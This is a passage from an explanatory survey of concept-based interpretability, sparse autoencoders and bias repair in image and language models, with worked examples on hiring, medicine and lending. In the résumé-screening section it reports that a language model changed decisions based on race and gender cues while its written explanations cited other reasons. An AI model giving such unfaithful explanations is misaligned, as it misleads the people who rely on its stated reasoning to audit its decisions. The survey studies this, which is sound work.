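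Evaluations of these features have been mixed. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a study of 113 tasks in which classifiers had to detect a known concept, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the original activations. This is unsurprising, because an autoencoder calculates its features from the activations and so cannot add information. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. When researchers trained one on speeches from the US Congress, one feature represented criticism of inaction by Congress, and another represented people named Katie or Kathryn, a concept hardly anyone would think to test.

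In one image classification example, the concept of a bride contributed most to the prediction "bridegroom". The autoencoder supplied that concept, so nobody had to suspect its influence beforehand.

Not every study of bias with sparse autoencoders involves discovery. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography and may rely on gender. It selects the relevant features with a probe trained to predict gender, so the researchers had already decided what to look for.

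### Automatic searches in 2025 and 2026

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and someone has to decide which are suspicious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate that decision for a vision transformer, a common type of image network. Its method flags a feature that the model relies on for a class if the feature rarely appears with that class in a mixture of three image collections. This method found spurious features for "freight car" and "hummingbird". But it would probably miss basketball jerseys, which often appear in pictures of basketball. It could also miss a hospital tag if every available collection contained it.

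*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients to identify biased concepts without bias labels. Its tests used standard datasets with known biases, including Waterbirds. Such tests are necessary because they provide a correct answer to check against, but success on them doesn't show how many unknown shortcuts a method would miss in a new model.

In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for unexpected associations in models that match images with text. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and another extracts objects, expressions and settings from the captions. The method then ranks the images by how highly the audited model scores their match to a query, such as "person", and compares how often each extracted item appears among the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection.

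The model AIMv2 returned disproportionately many Asian and smiling faces for the query "person". Compared with the whole collection, the share of images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results, "Asian man" 16.9 points higher, and "smiling" 12.3 points higher. On a second collection of faces, the differences were 16.8, 11.9 and 6.0 points. Across all the models, 14 of the 15 associations that Parent and colleagues could compare had the same direction in both collections. The query "good" also returned disproportionately many smiling faces, which could matter if someone used the model to select photographs of people.

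The captions don't have to be perfect. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in 60% of pictures with a smile and 5% of pictures without one. If 50% of the top results and 30% of the collection show smiles, the captions will mention smiles in 32.5% and 21.5% of pictures. The 20-point difference shrinks to 11 points but keeps its direction. Parent and colleagues prove that this happens on average whenever the captioner detects the item better than chance.

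Their proof assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. Suppose 30% of both men and women smile, but the captioner mentions 80% of women's smiles and only 40% of men's, and never mentions a smile that isn't there. If women make up 80% of the top results and half of the collection, captions will mention smiles in 21.6% of the top results and 18% of the collection. The model would appear to favour smiles when it favours women. SPELUNKA is therefore good for suggesting features to investigate, but an auditor would still have to test whether the model uses them.

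### The MONET audit of skin images

Another way to find unexpected features is to test many more concepts. MONET, an image-text model developed at the University of Washington and Stanford University, makes this practical because it can score an image for any concept a user types in, without hand-labeled examples. It was trained on 105,550 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks.

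MONET's developers used it to examine the ISIC collection, more than 70,000 magnified skin images that researchers often use to train cancer classifiers. They found that images with orange stickers were mostly benign. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) suggests that this may be because doctors often used the stickers on children, who tended to have benign conditions. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a patient is healthy. However, the team found this pattern by testing a list of 48 standard skin concepts and eight additions, one of which was "orange sticker".

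Testing a long list of concepts can still reveal an unexpected pattern. In images from a hospital in Barcelona, redness was more common in malignant cases, but in images from the Medical University of Vienna, it was more common in benign cases. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 there and 0.707 in Barcelona. To investigate the errors, the team grouped similar test images and used MONET to compare groups with many errors to similar groups with few. Redness distinguished several of the groups with many errors. In one of them, the classifier labelled 55 of 74 malignant images as benign, as one would expect if it had learned to associate redness with benign cases.

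This is useful safety evidence because it links missed cancers at a new hospital to a feature people can name, redness. The drop in AUC alone would have shown that the classifier was unreliable there, but not what to investigate. The link does not prove that redness caused the errors, because the groups may also have differed in other ways.

The team also tested the method on classifiers with a planted link between a skin concept and cancer. Across 100 runs, the planted concept ranked first on at least one list of suspect concepts 59% of the time, and in the top three on at least one list 89% of the time. Each run produced about 20 lists, so the planted concept had many chances to rank highly by luck. With 48 candidate concepts and independent, randomly ordered lists, the figures would be 34% and 72%. MONET did better than that, but an auditor who didn't know which concept was planted would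 also have had many wrong suspects to check.

An alternative is to use an image generator to find the features. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an audit that used altered versions of skin images to show which attributes had influenced the predictions of five melanoma classifiers, including the colour of the lesion and the presence of hair. A person can notice such differences without having listed them in advance, but the generator may change several things at once.

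### Limits of example sets and human readers

A concept's meaning depends on examples or labels, which can also be biased, whether an auditor names the concept or a method discovers it. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of concept labels for skin images. Among images of the same disease, annotators had marked erythema, or reddening, much less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if annotators marked erythema in half of the light-skin images, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones.

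Some of the difference may be real, or reddening may be harder to see on dark skin. Either way, a concept model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images. It might agree with the annotators when they overlooked reddening, so comparing the model with the labels would not reveal the error. The same problem affects MONET, because its team checked against SkinCon labels when they found that it identified concepts about equally well across skin tones.

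The choice of images matters even when the labels are accurate. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that explanations of the same model can differ greatly depending on which dataset supplies the concept examples. They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. For example, a network that recognises bedrooms more easily than lamps may not be using lamps to identify bedrooms.

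Discovered concepts avoid some of these problems, but people still have to understand them. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym, which means many people saw something different in the same group of segments. If one auditor calls a group "jersey" and another calls it "player", they may design different follow-up tests.

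The number of concepts also limits how useful an explanation is to people. In human studies, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder may supply thousands. Showing only the largest contributions makes the explanation readable and should reveal a dominant shortcut such as the bride, but it would miss a bias spread over hundreds of small contributions, like those that determined the "frying" prediction.

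## Removing a feature once it has been found

The argument for explanations depends on people being able to act on what they learn, for instance by correcting the model. Once an engineer knows that the knee model relies on the hospital tag, cropping the tag out of every X-ray and retraining may be enough to fix it. But cropping can't remove features such as a patient's sex or the strength of a scanner's magnet. For these, developers can change the training data, delete or reweight a concept inside the model, or edit a direction in its activations.

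### Changing the training data

One repair is to break the correlation between the shortcut and the label. In the knee example, 900 of the 1,000 X-rays fit the rule that a tag means arthritis. The 100 exceptions are 50 tagged X-rays without arthritis and 50 untagged ones with it. If the developer counts each exception nine times, tagged and untagged X-rays both show arthritis half the time, so the tag no longer predicts the label. But those 100 images now carry half the total weight, so the 1,000 images provide only about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. A large network may also just memorise the exceptions.

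Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, add pictures instead of weights. Their method, DISC, chooses the concepts to rebalance as well as doing the rebalancing:

1. Use an image generator to make 200 pictures of each of 224 concepts, such as "bed". The network's activations for these pictures give each concept a concept activation vector (CAV).
2. Cluster the training images within each class, using the activations and predictions of an ordinary classifier. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment".
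3. For each environment, calculate how training on its images alone would change the final layer's weights, and how far that change points along each CAV.
4. Compute the variance of this result across environments. A high variance suggests that the concept is spurious.
5. Blend pictures of the suspect concepts into training images of other classes without changing the labels. Train on the blended images, then return to step 3.

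Cats have much the same shape in every picture, while beds appear mainly in indoor ones. If "bed" scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, its variance is 0.13, while a concept that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a variance of only 0.002. Because of the high variance for "bed", DISC would blend beds into pictures of dogs, so that a bed no longer predicts the label "cat".

The table shows each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as dogs on beds. For skin lesions, it shows the AUC instead.

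| Task | Ordinary training | Best alternative | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Satellite images | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.551 |

Wu and colleagues report that their method, DISC, beat the best alternative by 7.5 percentage points on object recognition and 9.6 on skin lesions. The first gain is substantial. The second is less impressive than it sounds, because DISC still did only slightly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), which is far too poor for a clinic. The researchers used training sets that exaggerate the link between melanoma and seven artifacts, such as rulers and gel bubbles, and the other methods did worse than guessing on the test images.

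GroupDRO performed best on Waterbirds. It gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error, which requires a group label for each image but no explanation of the model. DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups on this dataset, so it had the same advantage.

DISC can work even when the exact concept is missing from its concept list. After Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed", the method picked "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" for cats, and accuracy in the worst group fell by only 0.2 points. For skin lesions, its top concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which the researchers matched to gel bubbles, rulers and ink. A related concept is good enough for rebalancing the data, but a doctor who read "stripes" might not think of a ruler.

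A single round of repair may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues chose the concepts only once, at the start, results on the satellite and skin images were worse than with randomly chosen concepts. The selected correlations weakened, but others could grow stronger. DISC also needs exceptions in the training data. If every cat in that data sat on a bed, the data would not show whether the cat or the bed mattered.

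### Deleting a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a developer can delete a concept by setting its weight to zero, or reduce the weight if the concept is relevant but has too much influence. This helped on Waterbirds, where the unwanted concepts were backgrounds, but removing gendered concepts from the activity-recognition model and retraining it did not reduce bias.

An ordinary network has no list of concepts to delete from, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on a network's activations to obtain one. They call their method for removing concepts SHIFT. They tested it on a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. Reweighting the training examples was impossible because none contradicted the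 rule "women are nurses".

The researchers estimated how much each sparse feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 most influential. For each one, they read passages of general text that strongly activated the feature and looked at the words the feature made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words, and set those 55 to zero.

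The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match a person's gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
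| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels, and much better for the worst-performing group. The sparse features were essential because the researchers could make sense of almost none of the individual neurons.

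Retraining on the same biased biographies did not bring the bias back, which suggests that SHIFT had removed most of the gender information the classifier could use. The result is strong, but it covers only one small model and two professions. Larger models need their own autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Autoencoders also miss part of the activations, in this study between 1% and 15% of their variance.

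### Editing a direction in the activations

The third repair changes the activations while the model is running. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the unwanted concept, such as a CAV for sex. The amount of the concept in a list of activations a is the dot product a · u. The projection edit subtracts it:

a′ = a − (a · u)u.

The affine version sets the amount to a chosen value b instead of zero:

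a′ = a − (a · u − b)u.

A common choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (2, 1) for men and (5, 5) for women. The difference is (3, 4), so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages along u are 2 for men and 7 for women, so b = 4.5.

Suppose a man has activations (4, 2) and a woman has (7, 6), with 4 and 9 as their amounts of the concept. The projection edit moves both to (1.6, −1.2), and the affine edit moves both to (4.3, 2.4). After either edit, later layers receive the same numbers for both people. But the projection edit moves the man by 4 units and the woman by 9, leaving both with less of the concept than the average person in either group. The affine edit moves them by only 0.5 and 4.5, and smaller changes are less likely to disrupt the rest of the calculation.

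A variant described in the survey by Gupta and Narayanan moves the activations onto the decision boundary of a linear probe, where the probe cannot classify the concept as present or absent.

### Language models that screen job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most detailed test of such an edit on a fairness problem. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each person. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averaged over all four.

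These instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points for the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks then added ordinary details about the job, such as the company's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

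Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. With the same description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking models to reason in writing removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt demanded high selectivity.

Every gap that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

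The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cues changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same military résumé. It treated the poor formatting and lack of private-sector experience as minor for Williams but decisive for Baker.

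Karvonen and Marks based their edits on short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, not on the résumés themselves. At every layer, they calculated the difference in average activations between the two races and between the two genders. They divided each difference by how much that activation normally varies and scaled the result to length 1. They then applied the affine edit for race and gender together, at every layer and on every token (a word or part of a word). In early tests, setting the directions to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

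The affine edit reduced the gaps, usually to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés without names, to which the researchers had added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the résumés that mentioned a historically Black university, and an edit using directions learned from explicit cues in other texts removed most of this gap. This is good evidence that the edit acted on something more general than a reaction to particular names.

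The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rate is the share of candidates the model chose to interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
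| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, moving both to a rate between the old ones changes the average by at most 6 points. An equally large gender gap would add at most another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must also have made this model more lenient. Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models chose better or worse candidates.

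Only the four models in the table received the edit, because it requires access to a model's activations during every calculation. The companies behind GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could apply it to their own models, but an employer that pays to send prompts to those models cannot.

### Later evidence on bias and editing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this edit on the same task. Other studies have tested whether the bias exists, and mostly found it in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models using paired applications for 6,006 real vacancies. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap by race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender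 biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities.

For some of the newest models, there may be little bias left to correct. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports no significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to candidates. It cautions that this does not prove the models are unbiased, because rerunning them changed their shortlists about as much as changing the cues did.

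The evidence on editing is mixed. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested a direction for expertise on a modified version of the same hiring task. Moving Gemma-2-2B's activations along that direction raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to 24.8%. This supports the idea that a single direction can influence decisions, but the researchers did not try to remove any bias.

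In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin et al. (2026) reduced bias in three language models by changing the activations of selected neurons, while preserving overall performance. On Llama-3.1, changing randomly chosen neurons generally reduced stereotyping less.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report less encouraging results. They tested four repairs on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. Two of the repairs were projection edits. One removed a direction at a single layer and weakened the preference for targeted stereotypes in only 35% of runs. The other removed it at the last five layers and weakened the preference in 42.5%. An edit that shifted this preference at random would weaken it about half the time.

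They also used a score that combines coherence with neutrality. If a model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one in 90% of cases and the stereotype to its opposite in 60%, the score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. Across all four repairs, this score improved significantly in 20.6% of evaluations for the targeted kind of bias and worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations for the other kinds.

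These results do not refute Karvonen and Marks, who edited larger models at every layer, used the affine version and measured decisions instead of preferences between sentences. Neither study shows which of these differences matters, so an edit that works in one setting needs a new test in another. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models, which roughly halved the bias and transferred poorly to other prompts.

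The tests should also cover other groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), the hiring regression for one version of GLM 4 has a coefficient of −0.13 for candidates over 40, compared with 0.03 for Black candidates and zero for women. An edit for race and gender does not target the disability or age penalty, and Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edit changed either one.

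### What an edit leaves behind

In the two-activation example, the affine edit moves both groups' averages to (3.5, 3). Once the averages are identical, training a linear probe on the activations yields nothing useful about a person's group. Karvonen and Marks rescale their direction, so it no longer points exactly from one average to the other, and some linear information about group may remain.

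Information about a feature can survive even a perfect linear edit. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for men and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for women, each equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear edit has no difference in averages to remove. But the product of the two activations is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and a later layer could learn to compute something equivalent. Chand and colleagues cite a related finding by Gonen and Goldberg that words with similar gender associations still clustered together after a projection had removed the gender direction.

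The cues to a candidate's gender also remain in the text. If a developer edits only one layer, later layers may recover the gender from information elsewhere in the activations. Editing every layer and every token makes this harder, but an auditor still has to measure the decisions afterwards.

### When removal makes a model less accurate

Race and gender should not affect whether an IT worker gets an interview. In medicine, however, sex can be relevant, and removing it may harm one group more than another. Suppose a blood value below 13 indicates a disease in men, while the threshold for women is 12. A clinic has 800 male and 200 female patients, and in each group 10% have values spread evenly between 12 and 13. A model that uses the patient's sex makes no mistakes. If sex is removed, the single cut-off with the fewest errors is 13, which is right for every man but wrongly diagnoses 20 of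 the 200 women.

Removing a truly spurious feature can also cause problems. Wu and colleagues, citing Khani and Liang (2021), warn that simply removing such features from the training data can introduce noise and make a model overfit. This is partly why they blend concepts into the other classes.

Permanently deleting a feature is also a problem when it is harmful in one task but useful in another. For example, a language model that ignores gender when screening applicants may still need information about gender to translate a letter correctly. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that removing a neuron prevents the model from adapting to a new context, and proposes masking the neuron temporarily instead.

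### Repairs that need no explanation

Karvonen and Marks knew from the start that they should examine race and gender. They measured the gaps by changing names and counting the models' decisions, without looking inside the models. When the attribute is already known, the question is whether editing the activations works better than simpler repairs.

Removing the feature worked better than the four anti-bias prompts it was compared with, and *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that such prompts were often ineffective in hiring tests. Deleting names and pronouns removes those cues more reliably, but it leaves proxies such as the university. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found better outcomes for candidates with markers associated with Chinese people, such as speaking Mandarin.

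An employer could also submit each résumé under several names and average the answers. Candidates whose résumés differ only in the name would then get the same average, even if the model's activations are inaccessible. Averaging does not remove the effect of the university or other cues that the employer did not think to vary. Activation editing has an advantage here because it can reduce the effect of such cues. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* warns that naive use of counterfactual data augmentation, a strategy similar to this averaging, does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals.

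Developers who can retrain and have the right labels may not need an explanation. GroupDRO beat DISC on Waterbirds, and training on balanced biographies gave slightly better results for the worst group than SHIFT. Even when the training data contained only male professors and female nurses, a developer who suspected that the classifier used gender could have swapped the names and pronouns in the biographies. SHIFT would be most useful against a signal that nobody suspected. Marks and colleagues designed it to work without advance knowledge of the signal, but they had chosen gender as the signal before they judged the features.

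## What knowing a model's features shows about fairness

Most repairs for bias try to stop a model from using a person's sex or race. Whether that makes the model fair depends on the kind of fairness. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) distinguish procedural fairness, which requires a process that relies on appropriate features, from distributive fairness, which requires outcomes that spread benefits and errors acceptably across groups. Concept explanations give evidence about the process, whereas demographic parity and equalised odds measure outcomes.

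The law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a sensitive attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. An auditor can find the disadvantage by counting decisions, but deciding whether the employer or lender can justify it requires judging the rule's purpose.

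### When process and outcome disagree

Four invented models show how far the two kinds of fairness can diverge:

| Model | Uses sex? | Result for men | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee model with few women in its training data | No | Finds 90% of arthritis cases | Finds 70% of arthritis cases |
| Hiring model that rejects anyone with a career break | No | Shortlists 45% | Shortlists 30% |
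| Blood test with one cut-off | No | Misdiagnoses nobody | Misdiagnoses 10% |
| Blood test with a cut-off for each sex | Yes | Misdiagnoses nobody | Misdiagnoses nobody |

The knee model is a concept bottleneck that diagnoses arthritis whenever it detects a narrowed joint. In this example, every patient with arthritis has a narrowed joint. The training data contained 9,000 men and 1,000 women, so the model learned what narrowing looks like mainly from men's knees. It has no gendered concept and applies the same final rule to everyone, yet it misses three times as many cases in women. Adding more X-rays of women to the training data might reduce this gap, but deleting concepts would not.

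Suppose the hiring model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 10% of the men and 40% of the women have taken a career break of more than a year. The model rejects everyone who has taken such a break and shortlists half of the rest, or 450 men and 300 women. The women's shortlisting rate is 67% of the men's. In the US, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact. An explanation that names "career break" would be accurate and would not mention sex. If breaks don't predict how well people do the job, the rule excludes 400 women and 100 men for no good reason. If recent practice matters, as it might for a surgeon, the employer has a better case for some rule about career breaks, though perhaps not for this one.

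In the earlier example of a blood test for a disease with different thresholds for men and women, the model that uses sex is the fairer one. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which using a sensitive attribute left women or Black people better off. They also cite evidence that people object less to a sensitive feature once they learn it makes a model more accurate or equalises its error rates.

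A model can also produce equal outcomes by an unfair process. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in demographic group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Suppose it computes 3 × income − debt for the first group and 2 × income − 2 × debt for the second, and approves scores above 5. With an income of 5 and a debt of 1, the two applicants score 14 and 8, so both get the loan. With a debt of 3, they would score 12 and 4, and only the first would get it. If few applicants have debts that large, approval rates could look equal for years, but a faithful explanation would immediately show that the model scores the two groups differently.

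Tong and Kagal's doctor and nurse networks are a real example of the mismatch. The researchers examined 200 saliency maps from each of the five networks and counted those that highlighted the face, hair or other gendered features. The share stayed between 16% and 20%, although the accuracy gap between groups ranged from 2.0 to 25.9 percentage points. Even for the network trained on balanced data, the share was 16%.

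Another measure followed the accuracy gap more closely. Among the predictions with gendered maps, Tong and Kagal compared how often each network was wrong about men and about women. The difference was 10.8 points for the balanced network and 59.6 points for the one whose training data contained only male doctors and female nurses. But this calculation requires the correct answers and each person's gender, so it partly measures outcomes.

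### Whether explanations lead to fairer lending decisions

If a person makes the final decision, an explanation might help them notice and correct a model's bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people in the US in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. With the help of a model's prediction, participants predicted whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time.

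The researchers added an invented gender to real loan records, making late repayment more common among women. For the applicants that participants saw, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

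The table shows how the charts changed people's judgements of the first ten applicants.

| Effect of the explanation | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the chart showed that the model used gender, people recognised the unfairness but still made less equal decisions than people without a chart. When the model used the applicant's university, they did not recognise the bias and followed it. One participant wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

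Goyal and colleagues then told all participants that the model had failed the 80% test, and told some of those who saw universities which ones women mostly attended. When people had this information and the charts, their acceptance rate for women rose by 10 percentage points, and the ratio between women's and men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16. But the ratio was not significantly higher than among people who had received neither charts nor warnings (a difference of 0.03). The warnings seem to have done little more than undo the harm from the charts.

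In the study's invented data, women were more likely to repay late, so accepting fewer of them made people's predictions more accurate, by about 4 points where gender was shown and 2 points where the university was shown. The explanations made acceptance rates less equal, which is unfair by the standard of demographic parity but not by every standard.

### Whether people correct the right mistakes

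Schoeffer and colleagues measured unfairness by errors instead. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same eight correct and six incorrect recommendations. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw highlighted words from a model that used only job-related vocabulary, such as "research". A third saw highlighted words from a model that used vocabulary associated with gender, such as "husband". The researchers had selected biographies on which the two models agreed, so the model that used only job-related words made the same stereotyped mistakes as the other.

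People rated the model as fairer when explanations highlighted job-related words (3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54). Participants in all three groups were correct about 57% to 59% of the time, with no significant difference, but the explanations changed which mistakes they made. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of female professors and 21.9% of male professors as teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

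The gap shrank because people who saw gendered words became more willing to overrule the model whenever it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also wrongly labelled more male professors as teachers. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted relevant words, but they were no more accurate when they did.

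Errors became more equal between men and women, but the number of people with the wrong label hardly changed, so whether this counts as progress depends on the aim. The result also depended on the direction of the model's mistakes. If the model had wrongly labelled female teachers as professors, the same suspicion of gendered words might have led people to leave those errors uncorrected.

### A positive result that chance could explain

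Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Each of 48 participants made parole decisions with no help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers adapted real criminal records so that each criminal history appeared equally often for both sexes and for Black and white candidates. They simulated the recommendations and the charts.

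For each person, they measured how far accuracy differed between groups of candidates, ignoring which group did better. The average differences fell sharply:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Difference by sex | Difference by race | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
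| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The last column shows the difference expected from a participant who has no bias and is right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy in all three conditions. This participant judges only four men and four women in the first condition, so luck can easily produce three right answers for one sex and two for the other, a difference of 25 points. Luck tends to produce smaller differences when there are 16 candidates of each sex. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But the expected differences are so close to the reported ones that the study gives little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

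### What these experiments imply for concepts

The lending, biography and parole studies all used explanations based on words or recorded features. No published experiment appears to have tested whether concept explanations lead people to make fairer decisions. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people noticed a faulty model, but did not involve fairness.

In the lending study, "university" had as clear a name as most concepts, but people needed to know which colleges were for women before they could see the problem. A concept such as "necktie" has a more obvious link to sex. But when the charts listed gender itself, people's decisions became less equal. Naming a feature solves only part of the problem, because people also need to know what to do about it in each case.

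Explanations may be more useful to developers than to people making individual decisions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this automatically on models that detect hate speech. They calculated how much a prediction relied on words that identify a group, then replaced those words with words for another group and measured how much the prediction changed. The best explanation methods reliably flagged the predictions that changed most. Penalising reliance on such words during training also helped reduce bias. But the explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, which is closer to what an auditor has to do when certifying a model.

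### When explanations are themselves unequal

An explanation can be faithful for most people but misleading for a minority. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often simple surrogate models agreed with the complex models they were meant to explain. They used data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and repeat offending. Agreement differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the overall average. Balancing the groups when training the surrogates often reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

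Such errors can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 40% of women, while a surrogate approves 50% of men and 48% of women. The real gap is 10 points, but the surrogate shows only 2. In each group, the surrogate's approval rate equals the model's rate plus the surrogate's average error, so the gap is off by the difference between these errors, here 8 − 0 = 8 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove this relationship in general. If women make up only a tenth of applicants, the surrogate's overall approval rate is off by just 0.8 points, and an auditor who checks only that rate would see almost nothing wrong.

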